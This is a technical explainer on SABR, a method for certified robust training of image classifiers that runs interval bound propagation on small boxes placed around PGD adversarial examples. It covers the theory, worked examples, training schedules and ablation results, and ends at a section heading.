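# Certified training with small boxes around adversarial examples (SABR)

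## What problem is training on small boxes meant to solve?

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) is a method for training neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove them robust to small changes in their inputs. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced it for image classifiers. SABR is a compromise between two older approaches that each work only up to a point. Adversarial training uses single bad inputs that an attack has found, while earlier certified training uses mathematical bounds that cover every allowed input at once.

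An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network misclassifies as a result. To make "very slightly" precise, researchers fix a number ε and let every coordinate of the input move by at most ε. The inputs within reach of a given input x form the perturbation ball:

$$\mathcal{B}^{\varepsilon}(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

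For an image, the coordinates are the pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each value shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the "ball" is a square in two dimensions and a box in general. A network is robust at x if it assigns the correct class to every point in the ball.

Standard accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage for which a program called a verifier proves that the network classifies every point in the surrounding ball correctly. It depends on the verifier as well as on the network. For instance, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver ten minutes per test image. If time ran out, they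 used a weaker method, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on how often a network is robust, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists.

### Attacking the network during training

A classifier outputs one score per class, its logits y₁, y₂ and so on, and picks the class with the highest. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an input of correct class t is

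$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(y,t) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,y_i-y_t}\Big)$$

Only the differences yᵢ − yₜ matter. When all of them are far below zero the loss is close to zero, and it grows as a wrong class catches up. Training for robustness replaces this loss with the highest loss anywhere in the ball, the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}^{\varepsilon}(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x'),t)\Big]$$

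Here f with subscript θ is the network with weights θ, and the average runs over the training data. Gradient descent handles the outer minimization. De Palma (2026) points out in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that computing the maximization inside the brackets exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and verification is NP-complete. Training would have to solve that problem for every image at every step, so in practice everyone trains on a substitute for the exact maximum.

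Adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the worst-case loss. A PGD (projected gradient descent) attack starts from a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes which direction raises the loss for each coordinate, moves every coordinate a small fixed amount that way, and puts the point back into the ball if it has left. After a number of steps, this produces an input with high loss, and training updates the weights on that input instead of the original. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justified this with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at an input that maximizes the loss, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD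 may not reach a true maximum, so the theorem is more of a motivation than a guarantee. In their experiments, however, the adversarial loss fell consistently.

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at one point in the ball. This loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss over the ball, and the gap between the two is unknown. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a handwritten eight and a small convolutional network. At ε = 0.1, an attack with 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts found only images that the network still classified as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

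Adversarially trained networks hold up well against attacks in practice, but they lack proofs of robustness. According to De Palma, verifiers still failed to certify them in reasonable time as of February 2026, despite sustained progress in verification.

### Bounding every input at once

Interval bound propagation (IBP) approaches the worst-case loss from above. It computes, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's value for every input in the ball. Describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, both vectors, so that coordinate i runs from cᵢ − rᵢ to cᵢ + rᵢ. At the input, c is x and every entry of r is ε. Two rules then suffice:

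- A linear layer with weights W and biases b maps the centre to Wc + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
- A ReLU acts on both ends of the interval, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For a single layer, each rule gives the smallest box that contains all possible outputs, but stacking layers introduces error. For example, a network might have one input x in [−1, 1], first-layer weights (1, 1), second-layer weights (2, −1), and no biases or ReLU. Both hidden units equal x, so the output is 2x − x = x and its true range is [−1, 1]. IBP starts from centre 0 and radius 1 and correctly gives each hidden unit radius 1. It then gives the output radius 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, hence the interval [−3, 3]. An output of 3 would require one hidden unit to be 1 while the other was −1. This is impossible because both equal x, but their separate intervals don't show that they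 are equal. With a ReLU on each hidden unit, the true output is max(0, x), which ranges over [0, 1], but IBP gives [−1, 2].

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form for networks with only linear layers. With two layers, the smallest possible output box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's radius can be larger because taking absolute values layer by layer prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling, as they can in the product W₂W₁. In the example, this is the difference between |2 − 1| and |2| + |−1|.

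At least IBP errs in one direction only. A bound on the worst case is sound if it is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true worst case, and unsound if it might fall below. To make a training loss out of IBP, one computes an upper bound uᵢ on each difference yᵢ − yₜ over the ball and puts these bounds into the cross-entropy. The result is the robust cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,u_i}\Big)\;\ge\; \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}^{\varepsilon}(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x'),t)$$

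The inequality holds because cross-entropy rises with each difference, so putting in values that are at least as large cannot lower it. IBP training minimizes this quantity, a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. And if every uᵢ is negative, the same calculation proves the network robust on that ball. (Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds a little by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction yᵢ − yₜ, so that no extra error arises between the two.)

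A large part of such a loss can be approximation error. Müller and colleagues give the example of a small two-class network whose true worst-case difference is −0.3, which means the network is robust. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6, which is too loose to prove this. The loss is about 0.55 when computed from the true value and about 1.04 when computed from the IBP bound, so nearly half of what training would try to reduce is approximation error.

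Surprisingly, training with such a loss works. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that the network changes during training until the loose bounds become tight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, IBP alone bounded the trained network's error at 8.21%, and the exact solver lowered this only to 8.05%. The best previous verified error was 19.32%. To keep training stable, they had to start at ε = 0, raise it slowly, and mix in the ordinary loss. The method is also fast, since the bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. One pass through the training data with their small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

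### Looser bounds, better training

Methods with tighter bounds than IBP, such as CROWN and DeepZ, turned out to be worse for training, although they are clearly better for verifying an ordinary finished network. They track linear relations between neurons, whereas IBP keeps only a separate interval for each neuron. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bounds, using each kind both to train and to certify at ε = 0.3. Their tightness score measures how much each kind can certify on one fixed, ordinarily trained network across a range of radii, with higher scores meaning tighter bounds.

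| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it can certify everything IBP can. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimizer, hBox training would therefore do at least as well as IBP training. In practice it did worse, by three points in the table and by nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes (20.0% against 29.0% at ε = 8/255). Better weights exist but training fails to find them, so the problem must lie in the optimization.

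They trace the difficulty to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. CROWN switches between two lower bounds for a ReLU, depending on which end of its input interval is further from zero. Consider the output 1 + max(0, x + w), with x in [−1, 1] and a single trainable weight w. While w is just below zero, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w passes zero the bound drops to nearly 0, although the true minimum has not moved from 1. A gradient computed on one side of such a cliff contains no information about the other side. (IBP, as it happens, gives exactly 1 on both sides.)

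The other property is sensitivity. When the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient, the IBP bounds change piecewise linearly in δ. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds change as ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with the network's depth. This makes the DeepZ and CROWN losses rugged, with many places where gradient descent gets stuck.

The 2021 evidence for this account was mostly correlational. Bounds with one or both defects usually trained worse than IBP, but CROWN-IBP (R), which has both, came out slightly ahead of it on one fully connected network (41.1% to 40.4%, on images of clothing). Stronger support came later from an experiment that changed the shape of the loss directly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averaged the loss over small random shifts of the weights, which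 removes the jumps and flattens the minor dips. IBP beat DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, by 91.2% to 90.0% certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly led by 91.9% to 90.5% with one of the smoothing methods, as expected if the shape of the loss had been the obstacle. The smoothing work came after SABR and has not displaced IBP, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

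In 2022, IBP was the natural starting point for training certifiable networks, but it greatly reduced standard accuracy. The most extreme figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet photographs of a thousand classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. Ordinary training gave 51.2% standard accuracy, adversarial training 48.5%, and IBP training 16.0%. The loss was smaller but still large on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The best IBP network in Müller and colleagues' comparison reached 66.8%, while methods that mixed attacks with bounds reached about 78%.

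The usual explanation is over-regularization, meaning that training constrains the network more than robustness requires. A robust network may compute 2x − x internally without harm, but IBP training penalizes this because the bound is wide. IBP training also penalizes unstable ReLUs, whose input intervals contain zero, so they may be on or off within the box. Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using IBP to compute the intervals. Over the whole ball, 1.18% of the ReLUs were unstable in the IBP-trained network, compared with 65.5% in the adversarially trained network.

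### What better verifiers changed

Those two percentages largely explain which networks a verifier can handle. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to prove robustness that really holds, and IBP is the one that needs the least computation. A complete verifier, given enough time, decides every case correctly, usually by branch and bound. A ReLU that is stable over the ball is linear there, so the verifier can treat it exactly. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], the verifier replaces the ReLU's graph with a larger region, typically a triangle of area −lu/2, which introduces error. If the resulting bound is good enough, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off, which removes that ReLU's error because it is linear in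 each case. The verifier bounds both cases, splits again where it must, and stops when every case has a proof or one of them produces an adversarial example. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each case and the answer is exact. But each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the running time is exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs.

These programs became much better around 2021. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2021 VNN-COMP, an international competition for verifiers, as evidence of how far exact methods had scaled up. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced MN-BaB, the verifier that Müller and colleagues later used. MN-BaB bounds groups of neurons jointly,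 which cut the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude on the paper's test networks.

The improvement was greatest where regularization was weak. Ferrari and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture on 100 images at ε = 1/255. Joint bounds and a new rule for choosing splits raised the number of certified images from 46 to 55 on the weakly regularized network, and from 63 to 67 on the strongly regularized one. On a deeper, adversarially trained network, MN-BaB certified 23 images, up from 18 with the best earlier verifier, but left 47 undecided. The other 30 were misclassified or successfully attacked. Complete verification of hard cases is still often infeasible on a reasonable budget, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

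De Palma and colleagues observe that networks trained directly on upper bounds, as in IBP, do not typically benefit from a more accurate verifier than the one used in training. On MNIST, the exact solver had almost no error left to remove, and lowered it only from 8.21% to 8.05%. Such networks had given up accuracy to satisfy a crude verifier when a much better one was available. Branch and bound could still verify a network with somewhat more unstable ReLUs and looser IBP bounds, as long as training did not abandon the bounds altogether. To train such a network, De Palma and colleagues added an interval-based penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training. SABR instead keeps IBP, with its well-behaved loss, and runs it on a box smaller than the perturbation ball, placed around the input found by a PGD attack.

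## How does one training step with a small box work?

Müller and colleagues write SABR down as two short algorithms, one for choosing the box and one for training on it. Take an image x of correct class t, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Clip the ball to valid pixel values, so that pixel i ranges from pᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) to qᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε).
2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε. The subselection ratio λ is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same throughout training.
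3. Run an eight-step PGD attack over the whole clipped ball, from a random starting point. Call the result x*.
4. Move x* inwards, where necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball. The new centre is x'ᵢ = min(max(x*ᵢ, pᵢ + τ), qᵢ − τ).
5. Propagate intervals through the network, starting from centre x' and radius τ. This gives an upper bound uᵢ on each difference yᵢ − yₜ.
6. Put the upper bounds into the cross-entropy.
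7. Add an ℓ1 penalty, which is a small constant c times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and update the weights by gradient descent on the total.

Apart from the penalty, this is the robust cross-entropy loss of IBP training, except that the bounds uᵢ hold only for the small box.

Clipping makes the box narrower for pixels close to black or white. The algorithm sets the radius τ separately for each pixel, as λ times half the width of the pixel's clipped range. This equals λε when clipping doesn't narrow the range. A completely black pixel at ε = 0.3 can only move between 0 and 0.3, so its τ is 0.15λ, half the usual value.

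The attack moves every pixel by 0.5ε in each of the first four steps, by 0.05ε in each of the next three, and by 0.005ε in the last. The first four steps add up to 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a pixel that starts on the wrong side can cross to the other.

The ℓ1 penalty encourages smaller absolute weights, which narrow the intervals because IBP multiplies radii by |W| at every linear layer. Müller and colleagues keep the penalty's coefficient c at 10⁻⁵ or below. The gain is modest, at least for plain IBP training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main certified training methods under common conditions. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they measured 55.5% certified accuracy without the penalty, 56.0% with c = 10⁻⁶ and 54.1% with c = 5·10⁻⁶.

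### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. The ball is the square from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions, and clipping doesn't change it. The box radius is τ = 0.02, so each coordinate of the centre must lie between 0.42 and 0.58. If the attack returns x* = (0.6, 0.43), the first coordinate moves back to 0.58 and the second stays the same. The centre becomes x' = (0.58, 0.43), and the box is [0.56, 0.60] by [0.41, 0.45]. The attack point is therefore on the right-hand edge of the box rather than at its centre.

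To follow the remaining steps we need a network. Let class 1 be correct, and let the difference between the two scores be

$$y_2-y_1 = 10\max(0,x_1)+10\max(0,x_2-0.4)-20\max(0,x_2-0.43)-7$$

Within the ball, the difference rises with x₁. It rises with x₂ up to x₂ = 0.43 and then falls, so (0.6, 0.43) is the worst input. The difference there is 6 + 0.3 − 0 − 7 = −0.7, which is negative, so the network is robust.

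IBP bounds the three ReLU terms separately. On the small box the first term is at most 6, the second at most 0.5 and the third at least 0, so the upper bound is −0.5. That is slightly too high, because the second term reaches 0.5 only at x₂ = 0.45, where the third is no longer 0. On the whole ball the same mistake is far larger. The second term can reach 2 there, which gives an upper bound of 1.0, and IBP fails to prove that the network is robust. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ gives:

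| λ | Box | Upper bound on y₂ − y₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the point (0.60, 0.43) | −0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | [0.56, 0.60] × [0.41, 0.45] | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | [0.50, 0.60] × [0.40, 0.50] | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | [0.40, 0.60] × [0.40, 0.60] | 1.0 | 1.31 |

### Between adversarial training and IBP

The box still contains the attack point x* after its centre moves to x'. In each coordinate, if x*ᵢ lies between pᵢ + τ and qᵢ − τ, then x'ᵢ equals x*ᵢ. If x*ᵢ is above qᵢ − τ, then x'ᵢ is qᵢ − τ, and x*ᵢ is at most τ away because it cannot exceed qᵢ. The lower edge works the same way. x* is therefore within τ of x' in every coordinate, so it lies in the box.

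The SABR loss is never lower than the adversarial loss at x*, because IBP gives a sound bound for the box and x* lies in the box. It is also never higher than the IBP loss for the whole ball, because the box lies inside the ball and IBP's bounds never get tighter when a box is enlarged.

At λ = 0 the box shrinks to the point x*. Every interval in the network then has radius zero, so IBP computes the ordinary output at x*, and the loss equals the adversarial training loss. At λ = 1 the box is as wide as the ball, so it must be centred on the middle of the ball. It then covers the whole ball whatever point the attack found, and the loss equals the IBP training loss.

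Between these two ends the loss changes smoothly, without jumps or reversals, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, prove. Their argument rests on the fact that the boxes are nested. In one coordinate, the ends of the box are

$$\min\big(\max(x^*_i-\tau,\;p_i),\;q_i-2\tau\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \min\big(\max(x^*_i+\tau,\;p_i+2\tau),\;q_i\big)$$

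As τ grows, neither end moves inward. For the same attack point, a larger λ therefore gives a box that contains the earlier one, and the upper bounds cannot fall. The ends also move continuously with τ, and so do the interval bounds in any network with continuous, nondecreasing activation functions such as ReLU.

Later methods could reuse SABR's choice of box unchanged because it is separate from what happens to the box afterwards. *TAPS* (2023) describes a variant, STAPS, that propagates SABR's box through only the first part of the network, then runs a second attack on the rest, searching within the intervals reached at that point. De Palma's SABR-Dist keeps the attack, the projection and IBP on the small box, but adds a loss term that pushes the network's internal features, anywhere in the box, towards those that a second, already trained network computes for the clean image.

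### The training schedule

IBP training goes wrong if it starts at the full ε, and SABR has the same problem and uses the same fix. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to two causes in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

The first is that interval widths explode in a freshly initialized network. Take a layer in which each unit has n inputs and the weights W are random with mean zero. The average width of the intervals grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

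$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

where the ½ is there because a ReLU halves the average width when its inputs are spread evenly around zero. With the common Xavier initialization this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for the largest layer they tested, with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = √(2π)/n. For a normal distribution the average of |W| is σ√(2/π), so the factor becomes exactly 1.

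The other cause is that IBP training switches too many ReLUs off. A unit that is off for the whole box outputs exactly zero, which is the narrowest possible interval, so gradient descent pushes units towards this state. But a network with most of its units permanently off has little capacity left for telling images apart.

Shi and colleagues add two penalties to counter these problems while ε is growing. One applies when the average interval in a layer is much wider than at the input. The other applies when the units that are on for the whole box contribute much more or much less to the layer's mean or variance than the units that are off for the whole box. Both penalties shrink in proportion to 1 − ε/ε_target, reaching zero when ε reaches its target.

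They also put batch normalization after every layer except the last. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the unperturbed images in the current batch. This moves the intervals back towards zero and so keeps more units active. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, full batch normalization raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 30.6% to 33.0% and the standard accuracy from 42.9% to 46.2%. Adding the new initialization and both penalties raised them further, to 34.4% and 48.3%.

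Müller and colleagues adopt nearly all of this. Their network has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. They train it for one epoch (one pass through the training data) at ε = 0, then increase ε to its target over 20 epochs on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Because λ is constant, the small box grows in proportion to the ball. Training continues at the full ε until epoch 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, and 180 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. They use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0005, which they divide by five twice near the end. They compute the penalty on ReLU states from the intervals of the small boxes.

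ada-research's *SABR* describes an independent implementation that follows the same recipe and uses the same eight attack steps and step sizes by default. It differs in at least one detail, as it passes the whole clipped ball to both warm-up penalties.

During the attack, Müller and colleagues apply batch normalization with averages accumulated over earlier batches. Mao and colleagues point out that, in implementations like this, the attack and the ordinary loss are computed on slightly different networks in the same training step. This rules out training on a mixture of the ordinary and robust losses. Mao and colleagues' code instead computes the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout the step. With this change, the best settings they found for SABR at the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 give the ordinary loss a weight of 30%. These settings also use a larger ε for training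 than for testing, 0.2 rather than 0.1 on MNIST and 3/255 rather than 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

SABR training on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took Müller and colleagues about 3 hours 20 minutes on MNIST, a little over 7 hours on CIFAR-10, and 57 hours on TinyImageNet. Shi and colleagues needed about 2 hours 40 minutes for 160 epochs of IBP training on CIFAR-10 with the same type of card. The attack accounts for most of the difference. Mao and colleagues estimate that an IBP step takes as much computation as two ordinary training steps, while a SABR step with M attack steps takes as much as M + 2. With eight attack steps, SABR therefore needs five times as much computation as IBP. Mao and colleagues' own runs used three restarts per attack, which should have made the ratio larger, but SABR took only 1.6 to 9 times as long as IBP, depending on the dataset and radius.

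Verification can take longer than training. Müller and colleagues report around 28 hours for CIFAR-10 and 34 hours for MNIST with MN-BaB, but only 2 hours for TinyImageNet.

### Does the position of the box matter?

SABR combines an attack, a projection and IBP. To test whether all three are necessary, Müller and colleagues changed one component at a time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They kept λ at 0.05 and evaluated each network on the first 1,000 test images.

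| Variant | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR (box placed by eight-step PGD) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the clean image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Box at a random position in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Box placed by a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Box may protrude from the ball | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of IBP | 80.3% | 56.7% |

With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such networks would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if their failures were independent, but they fail largely on the same images, which makes the error smaller. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six training methods in this setting, and the verifier certified none of them on 2,350 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, the expected number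 would have been 35. Randomness in training adds little, since three SABR runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points in certified accuracy.

The drop of more than 30 points for the centred and random boxes is far larger than errors of this size. All the boxes in the table have the same radius, so their size cannot explain the drop. A box centred on the clean image with λ = 0.05 lets each colour value move by only 0.1/255. Training on it is IBP training for a ball with a twentieth of the radius, but the network is then tested on the full ball.

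A random box can lie further out, but it almost never contains the attack point. To contain it, the box's centre would have to be within τ of the attack point in all 3,072 image coordinates, and the chance is at best about 1 in 19 for each coordinate. Both variants place weaker requirements on the network, which is consistent with their higher standard accuracy. The 3.7-point gain for the random box is fairly clear, but the 2.1-point gain for the centred box is less certain.

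The box needs some width as well as a good position. For an adversarially trained network (λ = 0), Mao and colleagues' verifier certified none of the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. So the attack point alone gives a certified accuracy of about zero, the small box alone gives 27% or 28%, and the two together give 61%.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the centred box, because λ = 0.05 is a poor choice for it. A centred box with λ = 1 is ordinary IBP, which reached 56.0% certified accuracy in Mao and colleagues' runs, compared with 63.6% for SABR. Relative to IBP, the attack adds about 8 points of certified accuracy and 10 points of standard accuracy (77.9% against 67.5%). The ablation includes no centred boxes of intermediate size, which might narrow the gap further.

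Müller and colleagues also computed the robust loss of trained IBP and SABR networks on boxes around clean images and around attack points. The loss was higher around the attack points, especially for small boxes, but this effect was small compared with the differences between training methods. Despite seeming to contradict the ablation, this result is compatible with it if training had already lowered the loss at the places where attacks used to succeed. Training that left out those places would not be expected to lower the loss there.

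Using an attack matters much more than how strong it is. The one-step variant computes a single gradient at the clean image and moves every pixel by ε − τ in the direction that raises the loss. In the two-pixel example, this gives the centre (0.58, 0.42) and the box [0.56, 0.60] by [0.40, 0.44], which still contains the worst input. The 2.8-point drop on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but 1,000 images are too few to be certain. De Palma and colleagues kept eight steps for this setting when they trained with related losses, and used one-step attacks almost everywhere else.

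Letting the box protrude from the ball made no clear difference, with certified accuracy 0.9 points higher and standard accuracy 0.4 points lower. In the two-pixel example, the box would stay centred on (0.6, 0.43) and reach out to 0.62, so the network would also train on a few inputs that the test never uses. At λ = 0.05 the box protrudes only slightly. Protrusion would matter more for large λ. At λ = 1, a box around a point on the edge of the ball would extend to twice the allowed distance. The projection prevents this and makes λ = 1 equivalent to IBP training.

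The last row of the table is for CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. Certified accuracy fell by 4.3 points, more than chance would easily produce. If the tighter bounds had merely constrained the network less, which a larger box could offset, standard accuracy should have risen, as it did for the centred and random boxes. It stayed almost the same (80.3% against 80.4%), which suggests that tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimize even on a small box, as they do on the full ball.

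## Why is the loss not an upper bound on the worst case?

In the two-pixel example, the SABR loss was at least the true worst-case loss of 0.40 for every λ, because the attack had found the worst input in the ball and the small box always contains the attack point. If the attack stops at some other input, the SABR loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, and training then no longer minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

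The IBP bounds are sound for the small box, but robustness concerns the whole ball, and the bounds don't apply to inputs outside the box. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this when they define the loss. In their benchmark paper, Mao and colleagues divide certified training methods into those that use a sound upper bound and those, including SABR, that use an "unsound surrogate". They note that the unsound methods have worked better.

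### What the nested boxes guarantee

Because the boxes are nested, the SABR loss lies between the adversarial loss at the attack point x* and the IBP loss for the whole ball. The worst-case loss lies between the same two values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x^*),t)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SABR}}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x^*),t)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}^{\varepsilon}(x)}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x'),t)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

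These inequalities don't determine whether the SABR loss is above or below the worst-case loss, but they do limit the error. The SABR loss can underestimate the worst-case loss by no more than the adversarial loss at x* does, or overestimate it by no more than the IBP loss does.

Müller and colleagues point out that SABR would recover the original training problem if it could place the box around a true maximizer and compute the exact maximum over the box. In general, it is not feasible to find a true maximizer or to compute that maximum exactly.

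The ordering holds only for a fixed network and attack point. Because the attack starts from a random point, two runs on the same image may end at different inputs, and the run with the larger box may produce the lower loss. Networks trained with different values of λ also have different weights, so their losses need not follow the ordering either.

### An attack that climbs the wrong peak

The following example, made up for illustration, has one input coordinate and two classes. The clean input is x = 0 and the ball is the interval [−1, 1], so ε = 1 and the box radius τ equals λ. The difference between the wrong and the correct score is

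$$g(x) = -1 + 2\max(0,\,x-0.5) + 4\max(0,\,-x-0.5)$$

It is −1 in the middle of the interval and rises towards both ends, reaching 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. The worst input is therefore x = −1, which the network misclassifies.

A PGD attack that starts to the right of 0.5 climbs to x = 1, and one that starts to the left of −0.5 climbs to x = −1. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the slope is zero, so the attack doesn't move. With a uniformly random start, it finds the worst input only one time in four.

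Suppose it ends at x* = 1. The small box is then [1 − 2τ, 1]. The first ReLU term contributes at most 1 to the upper bound, whatever the value of τ. The second contributes nothing until the box extends past −0.5, which happens at τ = 0.75. This gives

$$u(\tau)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for } \tau\le 0.75\\ 8\tau-6 & \text{for } \tau>0.75\end{cases}$$

With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + eᵘ).

| τ | Box | True maximum of g in the box | SABR's upper bound | SABR loss |
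|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the point 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | [−0.6, 1] | 0 | 0.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.875 | [−0.75, 1] | 0 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | [−0.9, 1] | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.78 |
| 1 | [−1, 1] | 1 | 2.0 | 2.13 |

The true worst-case loss on the ball is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. For τ up to 0.75, the SABR loss is about half of that. It matches the true value at τ = 0.875 and exceeds it for larger boxes.

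At τ = 0.875 the match is a coincidence, since g is no higher than 0 anywhere in the box. IBP takes the highest value of each ReLU term separately, which would require x to be 1 and −0.75 at once. The resulting error happens to equal the height of the peak that the box leaves out. If the coefficient 4 were 40, the true maximum would be 19, yet the SABR bound would still be 0 for every τ up to 0.75. The gradient with respect to that coefficient would also be zero, so a training step would not lower the peak. A larger λ doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any λ below 1 a narrow enough peak fits in the part of the ball outside the box.

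However, training repeats the attack on each image in every epoch, from a new random start. When the attack in the example ends at x = −1, the box is [−1, −1 + 2τ] and the upper bound is at least 1 for every τ. The gradient then acts on the left-hand peak. A single SABR loss can miss a peak completely, but the peak remains after training only if the attack keeps missing it over many epochs.

### Why not cover the ball with small boxes?

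One could restore soundness by covering the whole ball with small boxes, running IBP on each, and taking the highest bound. In the one-dimensional example, two boxes of radius 0.5, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], give upper bounds of 1 and 0. The higher bound, 1, is the true maximum, whereas IBP on the whole interval gave 2.

The trouble is the number of boxes. A small box spans a fraction λ of the ball's width in each coordinate, so covering one coordinate takes about 1/λ boxes and covering d coordinates takes about

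$$\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so one training step on one image would need 10³⁰⁷² boxes at λ = 0.1 and still about 10⁹²⁵ at λ = 0.5.

Covering is practical for some other kinds of perturbation. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial patches, where the attacker changes only a small part of the image, and on geometric changes such as rotations. For these perturbations, the number of regions needed grows linearly with the number of input coordinates or doesn't grow at all. A rotation, for example, has only one parameter to divide, the angle.

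Complete verifiers also divide the problem into cases, but for inputs with many dimensions they typically split on ReLUs instead of pixels, as De Palma and colleagues explain. This avoids the huge number of boxes but can still take minutes per image, far too long for a training step.

### Shrinking the ReLU outputs

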